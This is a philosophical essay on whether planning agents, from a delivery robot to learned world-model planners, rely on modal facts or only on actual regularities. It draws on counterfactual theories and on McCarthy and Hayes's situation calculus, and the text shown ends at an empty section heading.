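# Do planning and counterfactual reasoning in artificial agents require modal facts, or only regularities in the actual world?

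## What the question asks

A planning agent is a person, animal or machine that chooses what to do by comparing the likely results of several actions. It performs only one of them, but its choice depends just as much on its predictions about the others. Philosophers disagree about why this way of choosing works as well as it does. Some hold that a successful planner must grasp facts about what is possible, in addition to facts about what happens. Others think that patterns in what happens are enough.

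A delivery robot in an office building has a parcel for the floor above and can go up by ramp or by lift. Its program predicts when the parcel would arrive by each route, and in what state. Both journeys are options, meaning actions that an agent evaluates before choosing, whether or not it then performs them. The robot takes the ramp. Its operators can check the ramp prediction against what happened, but on that occasion they have nothing to check the lift prediction against, because no lift journey took place. The program could have been badly wrong about the lift, and the morning's events would have looked the same.

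A modal fact is a fact about what could, must or would happen, as opposed to what does happen. The robot took the ramp. If it is also a fact that the robot could have taken the lift, or that the lift would have been quicker, that fact is modal. A regularity is a pattern in what actually happens, at any time and place. This definition is broad enough to include patterns in how lifts work in other cities, in next year's deliveries and in the results of experiments. If an engineer tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to send the robot up by lift, those journeys are actual events, and the pattern in their results is a regularity. Anyone who thinks that planning needs more than regularities has to show that it needs more than regularities in this broad sense.

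Some regularities seem more robust than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) compares the fact that nothing travels faster than light with the claim that no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown. Suppose both are true. The speed limit would still have held if the universe had contained more objects, but the claim about emeralds would have been false if a few monarchs had had different tastes. This contrast is itself modal, and much of the dispute is over whether something in the pattern of events accounts for it.

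### Representation, success and truth

The question of whether planning requires modal facts may be about what the agent represents, why using those representations succeeds, or what would make them true. Treating these separate questions as one makes the dispute look easier to resolve than it is.

We find out what an agent represents largely through psychology or, in the robot's case, by reading the code. In *Decomposing modal thought*, Phillips and Kratzer describe someone deciding what to pack in a box. The packer starts from a part of the actual world, the box and the things around it, and considers ways that part could continue, such as with books in the box or with a ceramic pot. On their view, a pigeon that has learned to peck a target for food does something simpler, since repeated exposure can build up the association without the pigeon weighing alternatives. A robot program that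 generates two continuations from the robot's present position is like the packer, while one with only a trained habit of turning towards the ramp under heavy loads is closer to the pigeon.

Experiments can help distinguish such cases. Phillips and Kratzer cite work in which twelve-month-old infants watched three yellow objects and one blue one bounce around a container with a single opening. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the blue object came out. When a barrier kept the yellow objects from the opening, they looked longer when a yellow one came out. This is early evidence that infants anticipate what can come out, and researchers could collect it without a theory of what possibilities are.

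Now suppose the robot's program does represent both journeys. We still need to explain why a robot that consults these representations does better than one that picks a route at random. In *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*, Vetter gives the example of someone drinking a mug of tea. If the drinker knew nothing about her own abilities, or about what can be done with a mug, she would have no reason to stretch out her hand for it instead of trying to stretch out her lips, and even her simplest actions would be guesswork. The example gives us good reason to think that agents need correct information about their options. It doesn't settle whether that information must be about what is possible, since information about how such movements usually go might be enough.

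The question is also about what makes modal statements true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* raises the puzzle with the sentence "it is possible for me to be a dentist". Normally a statement is true because the situation it represents is actual. The speaker is not a dentist, so something else must make the sentence true, unless one follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and rejects modal notions as incoherent. "The lift would have been quicker" raises the same puzzle, because it describes a journey that nobody made.

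An answer to one of these questions doesn't carry over to the others. A map can show a bridge that nobody built, so a lift journey in the robot's memory doesn't establish that anything in reality matches it. Ismael argues in *An Empiricist's Guide to Objective Modality* that agents need beliefs whose implications go beyond what happens, because they have to know what would follow from each of several acts, only one of which will occur. She declines to conclude that non-actual worlds exist for those beliefs to describe.

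### Kinds of possibility

Suppose the lift's motor burned out during the night and the robot has no report of it. The lift journey is still an epistemic possibility for the robot, meaning that nothing the robot knows rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the everyday example that, given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow. Epistemic possibility varies between agents, so a technician who has seen the motor can rule out a journey that the robot cannot. Philosophers often use a stricter notion, on which something is epistemically possible only if unlimited reasoning from the agent's evidence would not rule it out. A robot with half a second to think will leave open some possibilities that this stricter notion excludes.

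In another sense the robot cannot ride up, whatever it knows, because the laws of nature and the state of the motor together rule it out. Physical possibility, which philosophers also call nomic possibility, is compatibility with the laws of nature. The laws alone allow the lift journey, since the robot could ride up if the motor were replaced, but they rule out travelling faster than light. Most everyday talk of what someone can do holds fixed more than the laws, such as which doors are locked or which aircraft exist so far. A planner's options are usually possible or impossible in this narrower, practical sense.

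Metaphysical possibility is wider and concerns how things could have been at all. Many philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different, and on that view a robot that travels faster than light is metaphysically possible though physically impossible. Necessitarians hold that the laws could not have been different. Even the widest sense of possibility excludes some things that an agent may be unable to rule out. Gold has atomic number 79, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no substance with a different atomic number could be gold, even if it looked just like it. If a robot has gold charging contacts but no chemistry in its database, it cannot rule out that the gold in its contacts has atomic number 78. That hypothesis is epistemically possible for the robot but, if Kripke is right, metaphysically impossible. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson accept such examples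 but explain them with a single set of possible worlds and two ways of using a sentence to describe a world, so it is open to dispute whether epistemic and metaphysical possibility are two deeply different kinds.

Before the robot sets off, the program has not settled on a route, so both may be open only in the sense that the robot does not know which it will take. At the top of the ramp, the robot has a record that it did not take the lift, so ignorance no longer leaves that route open. Yet the question of whether the lift would have been quicker still seems to have a right answer.

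### Counterfactuals and possible worlds

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been different. It is easy to confuse with a conditional about what did happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) distinguishes the two with a well-known pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

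The simplest conditional in logic doesn't settle what would have happened if the robot had taken the lift, because it counts as true whenever its if-clause, the antecedent, is false. The robot didn't take the lift, so "if the robot took the lift, the parcel came early" and "if the robot took the lift, the parcel came late" both count as true. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, insists that the falsity of the antecedent is never a sufficient reason to affirm a conditional. Nelson Goodman had found a further difficulty in 1947. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but must not assume that the match stayed unlit, although that was also a fact. Goodman could not say which facts to keep without using other counterfactuals to pick them out.

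Stalnaker started with a test for deciding whether to believe a conditional, which he developed from a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey. In this test, you add the antecedent to your beliefs, change the others only as much as needed to keep them consistent, and see whether the then-clause, the consequent, follows. To explain when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. David Lewis developed a similar account at about the same time. On both accounts, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the possible worlds where its antecedent holds and that otherwise differ least from the actual world.

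The counterfactual "if the robot had taken the lift, the parcel would have arrived sooner" is true if the parcel arrives sooner in the relevant worlds. These worlds have the same building, the same lift and the same history as ours up to the moment of choice, when the robot turns towards the lift. If the power supply was sound that morning, worlds where the power fails halfway up are further from ours and don't count. They do count for "if the robot had taken the lift and the power had failed", so adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false.

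Stalnaker assumes a function that selects one world for each antecedent, whereas Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close. If the parcel arrives sooner in some of the closest lift worlds and later in others, then on Lewis's account it is false that the parcel would have arrived sooner and also false that it would have arrived later. On Stalnaker's account, which of these claims is true depends on the world the function selects.

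We can still have evidence about other possible worlds. Stalnaker considers someone who wonders what would have happened had he asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The boss has the same habits in that world, so it is relevant to watch how he treats a similar request from somebody else, or to ask the boss's secretary what mood he was in. Likewise, the robot's operators can check the lift's log or watch another robot ride in it. All of this evidence comes from the actual world, and each side in the dispute has to explain how it can support a conclusion about something that never happened.

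The truth condition also leaves open whether possible worlds exist, and what they are if they do. Lewis, in *Causation*, proposed to take counterfactuals at face value, as statements about possible alternatives to the actual situation. He held that other worlds are universes of the same kind as ours and differ only in what goes on in them. Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, agrees that there are many ways things might have been but denies that these are universes. He thinks a way things might have been is more like a property that the world could have had, and a property can exist even if nothing has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* adds a third conception, combinatorialism, which builds worlds by recombining the elements of the actual one. A programmer can use the same truth condition without adopting any of these conceptions, by taking the "worlds" to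 be settings of the variables in a simulator.

### Three answers

The question of truth has three main answers. The first is that modal facts are a further part of reality, which a complete list of actual events would leave out. The second is the Humean account, on which laws, chances and counterfactuals depend wholly on the pattern of actual events, so two worlds with all the same events could not differ in how the lift journey would have gone. The third is the deflationary account, on which modal talk is a tool for prediction and choice and doesn't need to describe special entities to be useful.

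Vetter is among those who posit something extra in reality. She thinks things have potentialities, such as a cup's capacity to move when someone pushes it, and does not reduce these to anything non-modal. The Humean position is named after David Hume, though Ismael, who rejects it, thinks Hume almost certainly did not hold it. Lewis developed its best-known modern form, so he believed both that there are countless other universes and that the laws and chances of this one depend on its events. Ismael's own view is deflationary, as is Amie Thomasson's. According to Kment's summary in *Notes to Varieties of Modality* (2021), Thomasson thinks people use modal claims to communicate norms, including norms for the correct use of words, and not to describe anything.

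Some positions fall between these. Kment's *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* reduces modality by defining possibility and necessity in terms of what explains what. But Kment also holds that laws of nature govern and explain events, which Humeans reject.

The question matters to people who build agents because they have to decide what a robot should learn from, even though its code runs the same way whichever answer is right. If regularities are enough, the builder has to find the right ones and gather data on them. If they are not, the builder also has to work out what else the robot needs and how it can get it when its sensors record only actual events. Testing raises a related difficulty. When a parcel breaks on the ramp, the operators will want to know whether the lift would have been safer, but they can't score the planner's prediction without treating some answer as correct.

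Lewis read his example of a counterfactual, *If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over*, as a claim about the worlds most like ours in which kangaroos have no tails. *Cartesian Counterfactuals* (1980), a memo in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, proposes to evaluate the sentence relative to a small, informal theory of the relevant aspects of the world. This is far easier to program than a comparison of whole worlds, but the programmer still has to explain what makes one small theory better than another.

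## How planning programs handle actions they never take

The idea of using a small theory to work out what would happen was already more than ten years old when that memo appeared. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by reasoning about the results of its actions. Such a program is a deterministic machine, so only one action will follow from its present state and inputs. They needed an exact sense of "can" in which the program still has alternatives.

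### A definition of "can"

McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a system of automata. A person in a room might be one automaton and the room another. An automaton is a device that is in one of several states at each tick of a clock and sends signals to other automata. Its next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives, and the signals it sends depend only on its present state. Anyone who knows all the starting states, and any inputs from outside the system, can calculate everything that follows.

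We find out what an automaton can do by cutting the lines that carry its output signals and treating the loose ends as inputs that we set. The automaton can bring about a condition if feeding in some sequence of signals there would eventually put the system in a state where the condition holds, even if the automaton would never send those signals itself.

A simplified version of their example has two automata, a controller and a counter, which both start in state 0. The controller adds 1 to its state at each tick. It sends the signal 2 when its state is 0 and the signal 1 otherwise. The counter adds the signal it receives to its own state, so n(t + 1) = n(t) + s(t), where n is the counter's state and s is the signal. The table shows a normal run and a run in which the controller's line is cut and the counter receives a 1 at every tick.

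| Time | Controller's state | Signal it sends | Counter's state | Signal fed in at the cut | Counter's state after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In the normal run, the counter jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. If a 1 is fed in at the start instead, it reaches state 1 at the next tick. The controller can therefore put the counter in state 1, but it never will. McCarthy (2000) sums this up as "I can, but I won't".

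The original example has a third automaton, which could also send signals to the counter but never does. It could not put the counter in state 1 whatever it sent, because the controller's first signal takes the counter to 2 or higher, and the counter never goes down. So the definition distinguishes what a machine could do but doesn't from what it couldn't do, even though the whole system is deterministic.

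McCarthy and Hayes think this is roughly the right notion for a program to use when it decides by reasoning. The program has not yet computed what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat as open anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. (Programs that can predict their own choices raise further problems.) If events outside the program's control also affect the result, the definition must specify whether one fixed sequence of outputs has to work whatever happens, or whether the outputs can respond to events as they come in. For example, a robot that can wait until a busy lift is free can do more in the second sense.

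What a person can do also depends on where we make the cut between him and the world. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't, because the limits of the muscles now count, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut further in, where decisions reach the part of the brain that stores his knowledge, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes don't look for a single best notion of "can". If we kept narrowing the notion, a person could do only what he actually does, and the word would be unnecessary.

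The same cut gives meaning to some counterfactuals. To evaluate "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", we take the state of the system yesterday, cut the nerves leading from the speaker's head, feed in the signals for striking and calculate what the match does. This also gives an answer to Goodman's question about which facts to keep, since we keep everything in the state at the moment of the cut and recalculate the rest. McCarthy and Hayes think a program needs counterfactuals like this to learn from its mistakes.

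This assumes we have already divided the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One treats each person as an automaton, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, and the two may disagree about what can bring about what. The first Martian's division seems better, because each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. McCarthy and Hayes also argue that few automata split into parts that exchange only a few signals, so one that splits in this way is very unlikely to do so in a second way. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has an objective, preferred status. But they only sketch the argument, which gives every automaton of a certain size an equal chance, and it is hard to see why we should think of the world as an automaton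 picked at random.

### Computing results and comparing them

McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) splits a decision into two stages, both of which can be deterministic. In the first, the agent works out which actions are open to it and what would follow from each. In the second, it decides which action has the results it likes best and performs it.

McCarthy writes the first stage with a function, Result(a, s), which gives the situation that action a leads to from situation s. In the second stage, an agent with two actions chooses a1 if it prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise chooses a2. He adds a formula stating that the agent does whatever it chooses. His example is "greedy John", who always prefers more money and would have two million dollars after the first action and one million after the second. It follows by ordinary logic that John performs the first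 action. The action he doesn't take is another argument to the same function, and the formulas don't mark it as a different kind of action.

Whether a system decides in this way depends on its internal structure. A noughts-and-crosses program that works out where each move would lead does so. Another program could make exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a stored table, without comparing consequences. McCarthy still thought that experiments could give evidence of whether animals decide this way. He suggested letting an ape use a lever to send a prize to the left or right through six baffles, each set to deflect it one way or the other, which gives 64 possible settings. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then succeeded on the rest without further trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it could predict the prize's path. The conclusion would be less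 secure if a simple rule learned from the first 32 settings also worked for the others.

The Result function comes from the situation calculus, a logical language that McCarthy and Hayes set out in 1969. Their version of the function has an extra argument for the person who acts. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, although a program only ever has some facts about it. Under one of their axioms, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key. The axiom covers every such person, key and safe, whether or not anyone turns the key. A planner can apply it to many hypothetical situations before acting, and several of these may have the same clock time. The program can give a new value to its variable for the current situation only by acting to change the world.

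The programmer also has to state what each action doesn't change. In another example, someone looks up a telephone number and dials it. To prove that the call would go through, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that the caller still has the telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m changeable facts, a program might need as many as n times m such assumptions. This is the frame problem, and it resembles Goodman's difficulty with the match. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals might help solve it.

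McCarthy and Hayes were cautious about what the function describes. A man asked how he would feel if he challenged someone to a duel might reply that it depends on what led him to do it, since he would be in a different state of mind if a drug had made him belligerent than if the words had inexplicably popped out of his mouth. They concluded that it is only an approximation to say that an action leads to a definite situation if the action will not occur. In their view, the function is defined only in certain representations of the world, and they called this a blemish. By 2005, McCarthy accepted that the results an agent computes are approximate and said that deciding what kind of thing they should be is part of the problem of building human-level AI. This fits well with a deflationary account, on which the function is justified because it helps the program choose. It doesn't exclude the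 other accounts, because there may still be something that the results approximate.

### Planners that use possible worlds

Some planners use logics with modal operators, which are symbols for phrases such as "necessarily" or "the agent knows that". On the standard interpretation, a statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world that counts as an alternative to ours. McCarthy and Hayes showed how to express this in ordinary logic, without the operators. They add a situation to each statement as an extra argument and write that the statement holds in every situation that is an alternative to this one. The possible worlds are then the situations of the situation calculus. For knowledge they used a relation called "shrug", which links two situations when a person in one might, for all he knows, be in the other. The translation gets clumsy when different situations can contain different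 individuals.

Epistemic planning, in which an agent's goals may include finding something out, often keeps the modal operators. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) uses a logic with one operator for what the agent knows and another for what holds after an action. Each world in this logic maps a basic statement and a sequence of actions to 1 if the statement is true after those actions and to 0 if it is false. A set of these worlds represents the agent's knowledge, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them.

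Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the lift is working. If we ignore everything else, its set contains two worlds. In both, "the parcel is upstairs" gets a 1 after the robot takes the ramp. After it takes the lift, the statement gets a 1 in one world and a 0 in the other. The robot therefore knows that the ramp would get the parcel upstairs but doesn't know whether the lift would. If it presses the call button and a light shows that the lift is working, it can discard the world with the broken lift.

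The two worlds in this example represent the robot's ignorance. The robot's two options are different sequences of actions within each world, so it would still have both even if it knew everything about the building. Each of the worlds Lewis and Stalnaker describe has a single history, but each of Belle's has a branch for every sequence of actions, including those the robot will never perform.

These worlds are mathematical functions, and we have little reason to think they are more than data structures. Belle notes that reasoning about action and knowledge can, under some conditions, be reduced to reasoning without modal operators, so a program may not have to store the worlds at all. The agent's set of worlds doesn't have to include the real one, and when it doesn't, the agent may have false beliefs.

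However, the translation into ordinary logic helps opponents of modal facts less than it might seem to, because it replaces "necessarily" with "in every situation", and most of those situations never occur. Lewis, who believed that other worlds are as real as ours, could accept the translation without changing his view.

### Planning with learned world models

The programmers of the situation calculus had to write their axioms by hand, but in many recent systems a neural network learns to make the predictions from recordings. Such a network is a world model, an agent's internal means of predicting what follows from a state and an action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one for a robot arm. The researchers first trained a network on a large collection of videos and used it to turn camera images into arrays of numbers, or encodings. They then used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to train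 a second network, which learned to predict the encoding of the next image from the encoding of the current one, the arm's position and its next movement. The training used no labels for the arm's task or whether it succeeded.

To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It samples random sequences of movements and uses the model to predict the outcome of each sequence one step at a time, with each prediction serving as the starting point for the next. It scores each sequence by the distance between the final predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal. It uses the best sequences to decide where to sample next, and repeats this several times. The arm makes only the first movement of the resulting plan, then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

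In one test, the system took 16 seconds to plan a single movement, drawing 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 in total. It carries out at most one of these candidates, and possibly none, because the movement it selects is the average of the last sampling distribution.

This way of planning worked fairly well in two laboratories absent from the training videos. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A system that had learned to imitate recorded movements succeeded in 15% and 10%. The samples were small, with ten trials per task in each laboratory, and the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as of the goal.

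*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the same kind of planner never succeeded at this task when given only the picture of the goal. To pick something up, the arm often has to move further from the goal before it gets closer. A short search rejects these movements because they score worse. A longer search is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and each prediction inherits the errors of the one before.

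The researchers added a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. It proposes a series of intermediate states, the original model plans movements towards the first of them, and both levels replan at every step. Success rose from 0% to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box, in 50 trials for each. The model that predicts individual movements had the same design and training data in both planners, so the gain came from the added level of planning. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, moving the goal from 25 to 75 steps away cut the single-level planner's success from 84% to 17% and the two-level planner's from 89% to 61%.

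*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) returns to something that looks more like the situation calculus by describing the candidate actions in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". This lets one model learn from several robots and simulators with different controls. Averaged over five simulated tasks, its plans succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier model of this type, although it did slightly worse than that model on a maze and on data from a real arm. The sentences are only inputs to a neural network, so there is still no axiom about the effect of moving left that a programmer could read and correct.

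Other agents use a world model only during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practises the video game Minecraft inside a learned model of it. The model generates imagined play and predicts the rewards, and training makes actions that lead to high predicted rewards more likely. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without taking any actions in the game. It then obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, a task that usually takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone. The previous version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing the game.

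When Dreamer 4 plays, it goes straight from the picture on the screen to a movement of the mouse or a keypress, without comparing consequences. By McCarthy's criterion it has no more free will at that point than the program with the stored table. Yet its habits come from predictions about actions that nobody took. The question of what makes such predictions reliable therefore arises even for some agents that do no planning when they act. (Whether an agent has to contain a world model in order to succeed is a separate question, on which there are mathematical results.)

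### Predictions that no recording can check

None of these programs needs a modal vocabulary to evaluate an option. A deterministic machine can represent an action it will never perform by passing it to the same function it uses for every other action. It is much less clear why the function should return good answers for such actions.

In the example of the controller and the counter, the counter never receives a 1 while it is in state 0. The rule that it adds each signal to its state fits everything that happens. So does a rule that is identical except that a 1 received in state 0 sends the counter to 7. The controller can put the counter in state 1 if the first rule is correct, but not if the second is. The system's history is the same in both cases, and a program using either rule would predict it perfectly.

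People who build learned world models face the same difficulty, and some deal with it by keeping candidate actions close to the recorded ones. *V-JEPA 2* limits each candidate movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unlike most of the training data. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses training statistics to set the starting point and bounds of the search for longer-range actions. The planner in *DexLatentWorld* (2026), which controls grippers and robot hands, also starts its search from a distribution fitted to recorded movements. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the assumption that similar movements have similar effects, and that this holds even for movements the robot never makes.

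Hafner and colleagues trained a model on videos from all three regions of Minecraft but gave it the players' mouse and keyboard actions from only one. They then tested its predictions in the other two regions, which look very different. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of a model trained without any recorded actions and 100 is that of a model trained with all of them, it scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another. This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about what the controls do. But they scored the predictions by comparing them with videos of games that people had played, so every action in the test was one that somebody took.

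They also trained a version on recordings of robots and let people steer a robot in generated videos through what the researchers call counterfactual actions, such as flipping over a bowl. They report that the physics in these videos is accurate. No camera recorded the real bowl turning over from that starting point, so this judgement has to rest on general knowledge of bowls and robots.

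## The argument that planning needs modal facts

Anyone who judges that the physics in a generated video is accurate assumes that there is a right answer about how the real bowl would have turned over. Philosophers who believe in modal facts think that planners depend on right answers of this kind whenever they compare options. We can reconstruct their case in four steps:

1. A planner chooses by comparing what would happen under each of its options, most of which never occur.
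2. We can explain why a planner reliably succeeds only if many of the conditionals it relies on, such as "if the robot took the lift, it would be late", are true.
3. What actually happens doesn't make a conditional about an untaken option true.
4. So reliable planning depends on facts beyond what actually happens.

Different philosophers defend different steps, and some who accept the premises reject the conclusion. Morales Carbonell, in *Epistemic projects, indispensability and the structure of modal thought*, quotes Stalnaker in support of something like step 1. Stalnaker thinks deliberation requires reasoning about what would happen in various situations, including some the agent knows will never come about. Vetter's example of a tea drinker supports step 2, because the drinker would be guessing without correct information about what she can do with a mug. Timothy Williamson defends a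 similar claim with an argument from evolution.

Ismael argues for step 3. Newton's laws allow a world in which all the birds flying over Australia change direction whenever the clock strikes noon in Sydney. This could be a coincidence or the result of an undiscovered law, and a complete record of the birds' flights would not settle which. The difference matters to someone deciding what to do, because it can make sense to try to bring about an exception to a mere regularity, but trying to do so with a law is futile. Ismael concludes that no description of the pattern of actual events could guide choice the way beliefs about laws and causes do. She still rejects step 4, because on her deflationary account these beliefs don't have to describe anything beyond that pattern.

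Maudlin is closer to accepting the whole argument. In *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, written in 1989, he argues that anyone who thinks counterfactuals are true or false must also accept laws of nature as part of the world. He allows that someone might instead deny that counterfactuals state facts.

### Indispensable ways of thinking

Morales Carbonell's argument looks similar but has a more cautious conclusion. He starts from David Enoch and Joshua Schechter's list of four projects that rational agents like us have to engage in: understanding the world, making decisions, planning for the future and evaluating ourselves. If a way of forming beliefs is indispensable to one of these projects, we have some justification for using it. Modal thought seems indispensable to planning, since a planner has to consider different ways of reaching a goal, what could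 go wrong with each, and what it can rely on whatever happens. So we have some justification for modal thought.

He uses "indispensable" to mean that no alternative would do the job better, which is weaker than saying that the job would be impossible without it. Critics might still object that people often choose well without consciously considering possibilities, and some psychologists think unconscious deliberation works better. Morales Carbonell replies that the evidence is unsettled and that an agent that has to decide may be justified in using whatever reasonably reliable methods it has. The objection is weak in the case of the delivery robot, because its program explicitly compares the two routes.

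Because the conclusion is about a way of thinking, it gives the robot's operators some reason to trust a program that simulates both routes, but no specific reason to believe that the lift is slow. It also doesn't establish that modal facts exist. W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in mathematical objects because mathematics is indispensable to science, and one could try to argue for modal facts in the same way. Morales Carbonell distrusts arguments of this type, partly because their premises, when fully stated, may already assume that the disputed things exist.

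A version of this complaint applies to the four-step argument, because someone who doubts that there are modal facts won't accept step 2's claim that conditionals about untaken options are true. But step 2 leaves open what makes them true, so both a Humean and a believer in other universes can accept it. The argument therefore isn't circular, although it won't persuade someone who thinks such conditionals are never true.

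Even if the argument works, it may establish only the modal facts that ordinary choices depend on. Morales Carbonell discusses an argument by Sonia Roca-Royes that we can evaluate everyday counterfactuals without knowing anything about the essences of things. If she is right, the robot's need to predict lift journeys gives us no reason to accept Kripke's claim that gold must have atomic number 79.

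### What the modal facts might be

Suppose the lift is stopping at every floor one morning. The program predicts that the robot would be late if it took the lift, so the robot takes the ramp. People who accept step 4 need to explain what further facts make this prediction true, and they have offered at least four explanations.

On Lewis's account, the further facts concern other universes. Bricker (2014) describes the view as the thesis that our cosmos is one of a vast number, with no causal or spatial connections between them. Our robot exists only in this one, but other universes contain counterparts of it, robots that resemble it closely enough in the relevant respects. The prediction is true because, in the universes most like ours where the robot's counterpart takes the lift, that counterpart is late. De explains in *On the Humphrey Objection to Modal Realism* that Lewis's case for these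 universes is an indispensability argument: they help us analyse so many things that we have good reason to believe in them unless a theory with more modest commitments offers the same benefits. De objects that this would show at most that we need merely possible things of some kind, not that they are located in space and time, as Lewis thought.

The view that worlds are abstract assumes less about what exists. In *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, Kment (2014) defines a world as a class of propositions that describes reality consistently and in as much detail as possible. One such description is wholly correct, and the rest are wrong to different degrees. The prediction about the lift is true because, of the descriptions in which the robot takes the lift, the ones closest to the correct description are also ones in which the robot arrives late.

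But there are also consistent descriptions in which the robot takes the lift and arrives early, so this account depends heavily on what makes one description closer than another. Kment thinks the answer has to mention what explains what. In his example, you turn down ticket 17 in a lottery with a chance draw, and then it wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, because your decision had no effect on the draw. If the organisers had used a different machine, however, some other number might have come up. Similarly, when we ask what would have happened if the robot had taken the lift, we keep the other passengers fixed, provided that the robot's choice of route had no effect on who was there. The abstract worlds are a convenient way to state the conditional, but facts about causes and laws are much of what makes it true.

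Defenders of powers think the further facts are found in the lift and the robot. Vetter distinguishes an agent's abilities from affordances, which are properties of the things around it that give it opportunities to act. Affordances are relative to the agent, so an adult can move a cup that a newborn can't, and a robot with no arm may be unable to use a lift that any visitor could use. On this view, the prediction is true because of what the motor, the doors and the robot's wheels are able and disposed to do. If the robot rolled into the lift, these powers would together bring it to the next floor late.

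One attraction of powers is that the robot's operators can discover them by examining the lift. Predicting a single result from a list of powers is harder. The lift may be disposed to stop at every floor and still go straight up if a technician intervenes, so the prediction that it will stop at each one also depends on nothing interfering. Vetter, like some other philosophers, denies that dispositions can be analysed as conditionals, and her account of modal knowledge starts with what things can do. Anyone who wants powers to make "would" statements true also needs to explain how powers combine.

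Maudlin takes laws of nature as basic, meaning that nothing more fundamental makes them laws. In his view, they specify how one state of the world develops into the next. To evaluate a typical counterfactual, he chooses a moment, changes the description of the world at that moment to make the antecedent true, and lets the laws determine what follows. In the robot's case, we take the moment when it turns towards the ramp, have it turn towards the lift instead, leave everything else at that moment unchanged, and use the laws to work out when it arrives. If it arrives late, the prediction is true.

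This closely resembles the way McCarthy and Hayes cut an automaton's signal lines to define "can". Their definition applied only within a given representation of the world, whereas Maudlin thinks the laws that determine the result are part of reality.

His recipe also shows why some counterfactuals have no clear answer. If a sniper shoots a politician called Tom, who is standing two metres north of Sue, it is unclear whether the sniper would have killed Sue had she been standing two metres further north. If we move her after the shot, the bullet hits her, but if we move her earlier, the sniper notices and adjusts his aim. Planners have less trouble with this ambiguity than historians do, because they make the change at the moment of choice, and the change is the option they are considering.

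Some laws may give only probabilities. If the laws allow the robot to arrive either late or on time after it enters the lift, Maudlin's recipe produces more than one outcome, and on one view "it would be late" then has no definite truth value. The laws still give the probability of each outcome, and a planner often needs only that. Step 2 should therefore cover conditionals about chances, such as "if the robot took the lift, it would probably be late".

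### Options as gaps in knowledge

An opponent of modal facts might object to step 1 by saying that a planner's options are only epistemic possibilities, which are open because the program has not yet chosen a route. *Modalizing* (Rees 2021) discusses Dorothy Edgington's version of this idea, in which an epistemic possibility is what someone considers when wondering whether something is the case. If the robot's options are possible only in this sense, we can learn from them about gaps in the robot's information but nothing about the building.

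This may well be the right account of what makes the lift an option, but it doesn't explain what makes the lift a good or bad option. A robot with no report of the burned-out motor can treat the lift as an open option, but if it chooses the lift, it will wait at the doors all morning.

The objection does show that step 1 requires only conditionals about both routes, not that the robot could have chosen either in some deeper sense than not having ruled it out. When the robot is choosing, "if the robot took the lift, it would be late" is not yet a counterfactual in the strict sense, because the robot might still take the lift. Maudlin's example is the claim that cancer will become more common if the ozone layer is destroyed. We would check this claim the same way whether or not anyone ever destroys the ozone layer. Likewise, the program can use the same calculation for the route the robot takes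 and the route it doesn't.

### Good choices from false predictions

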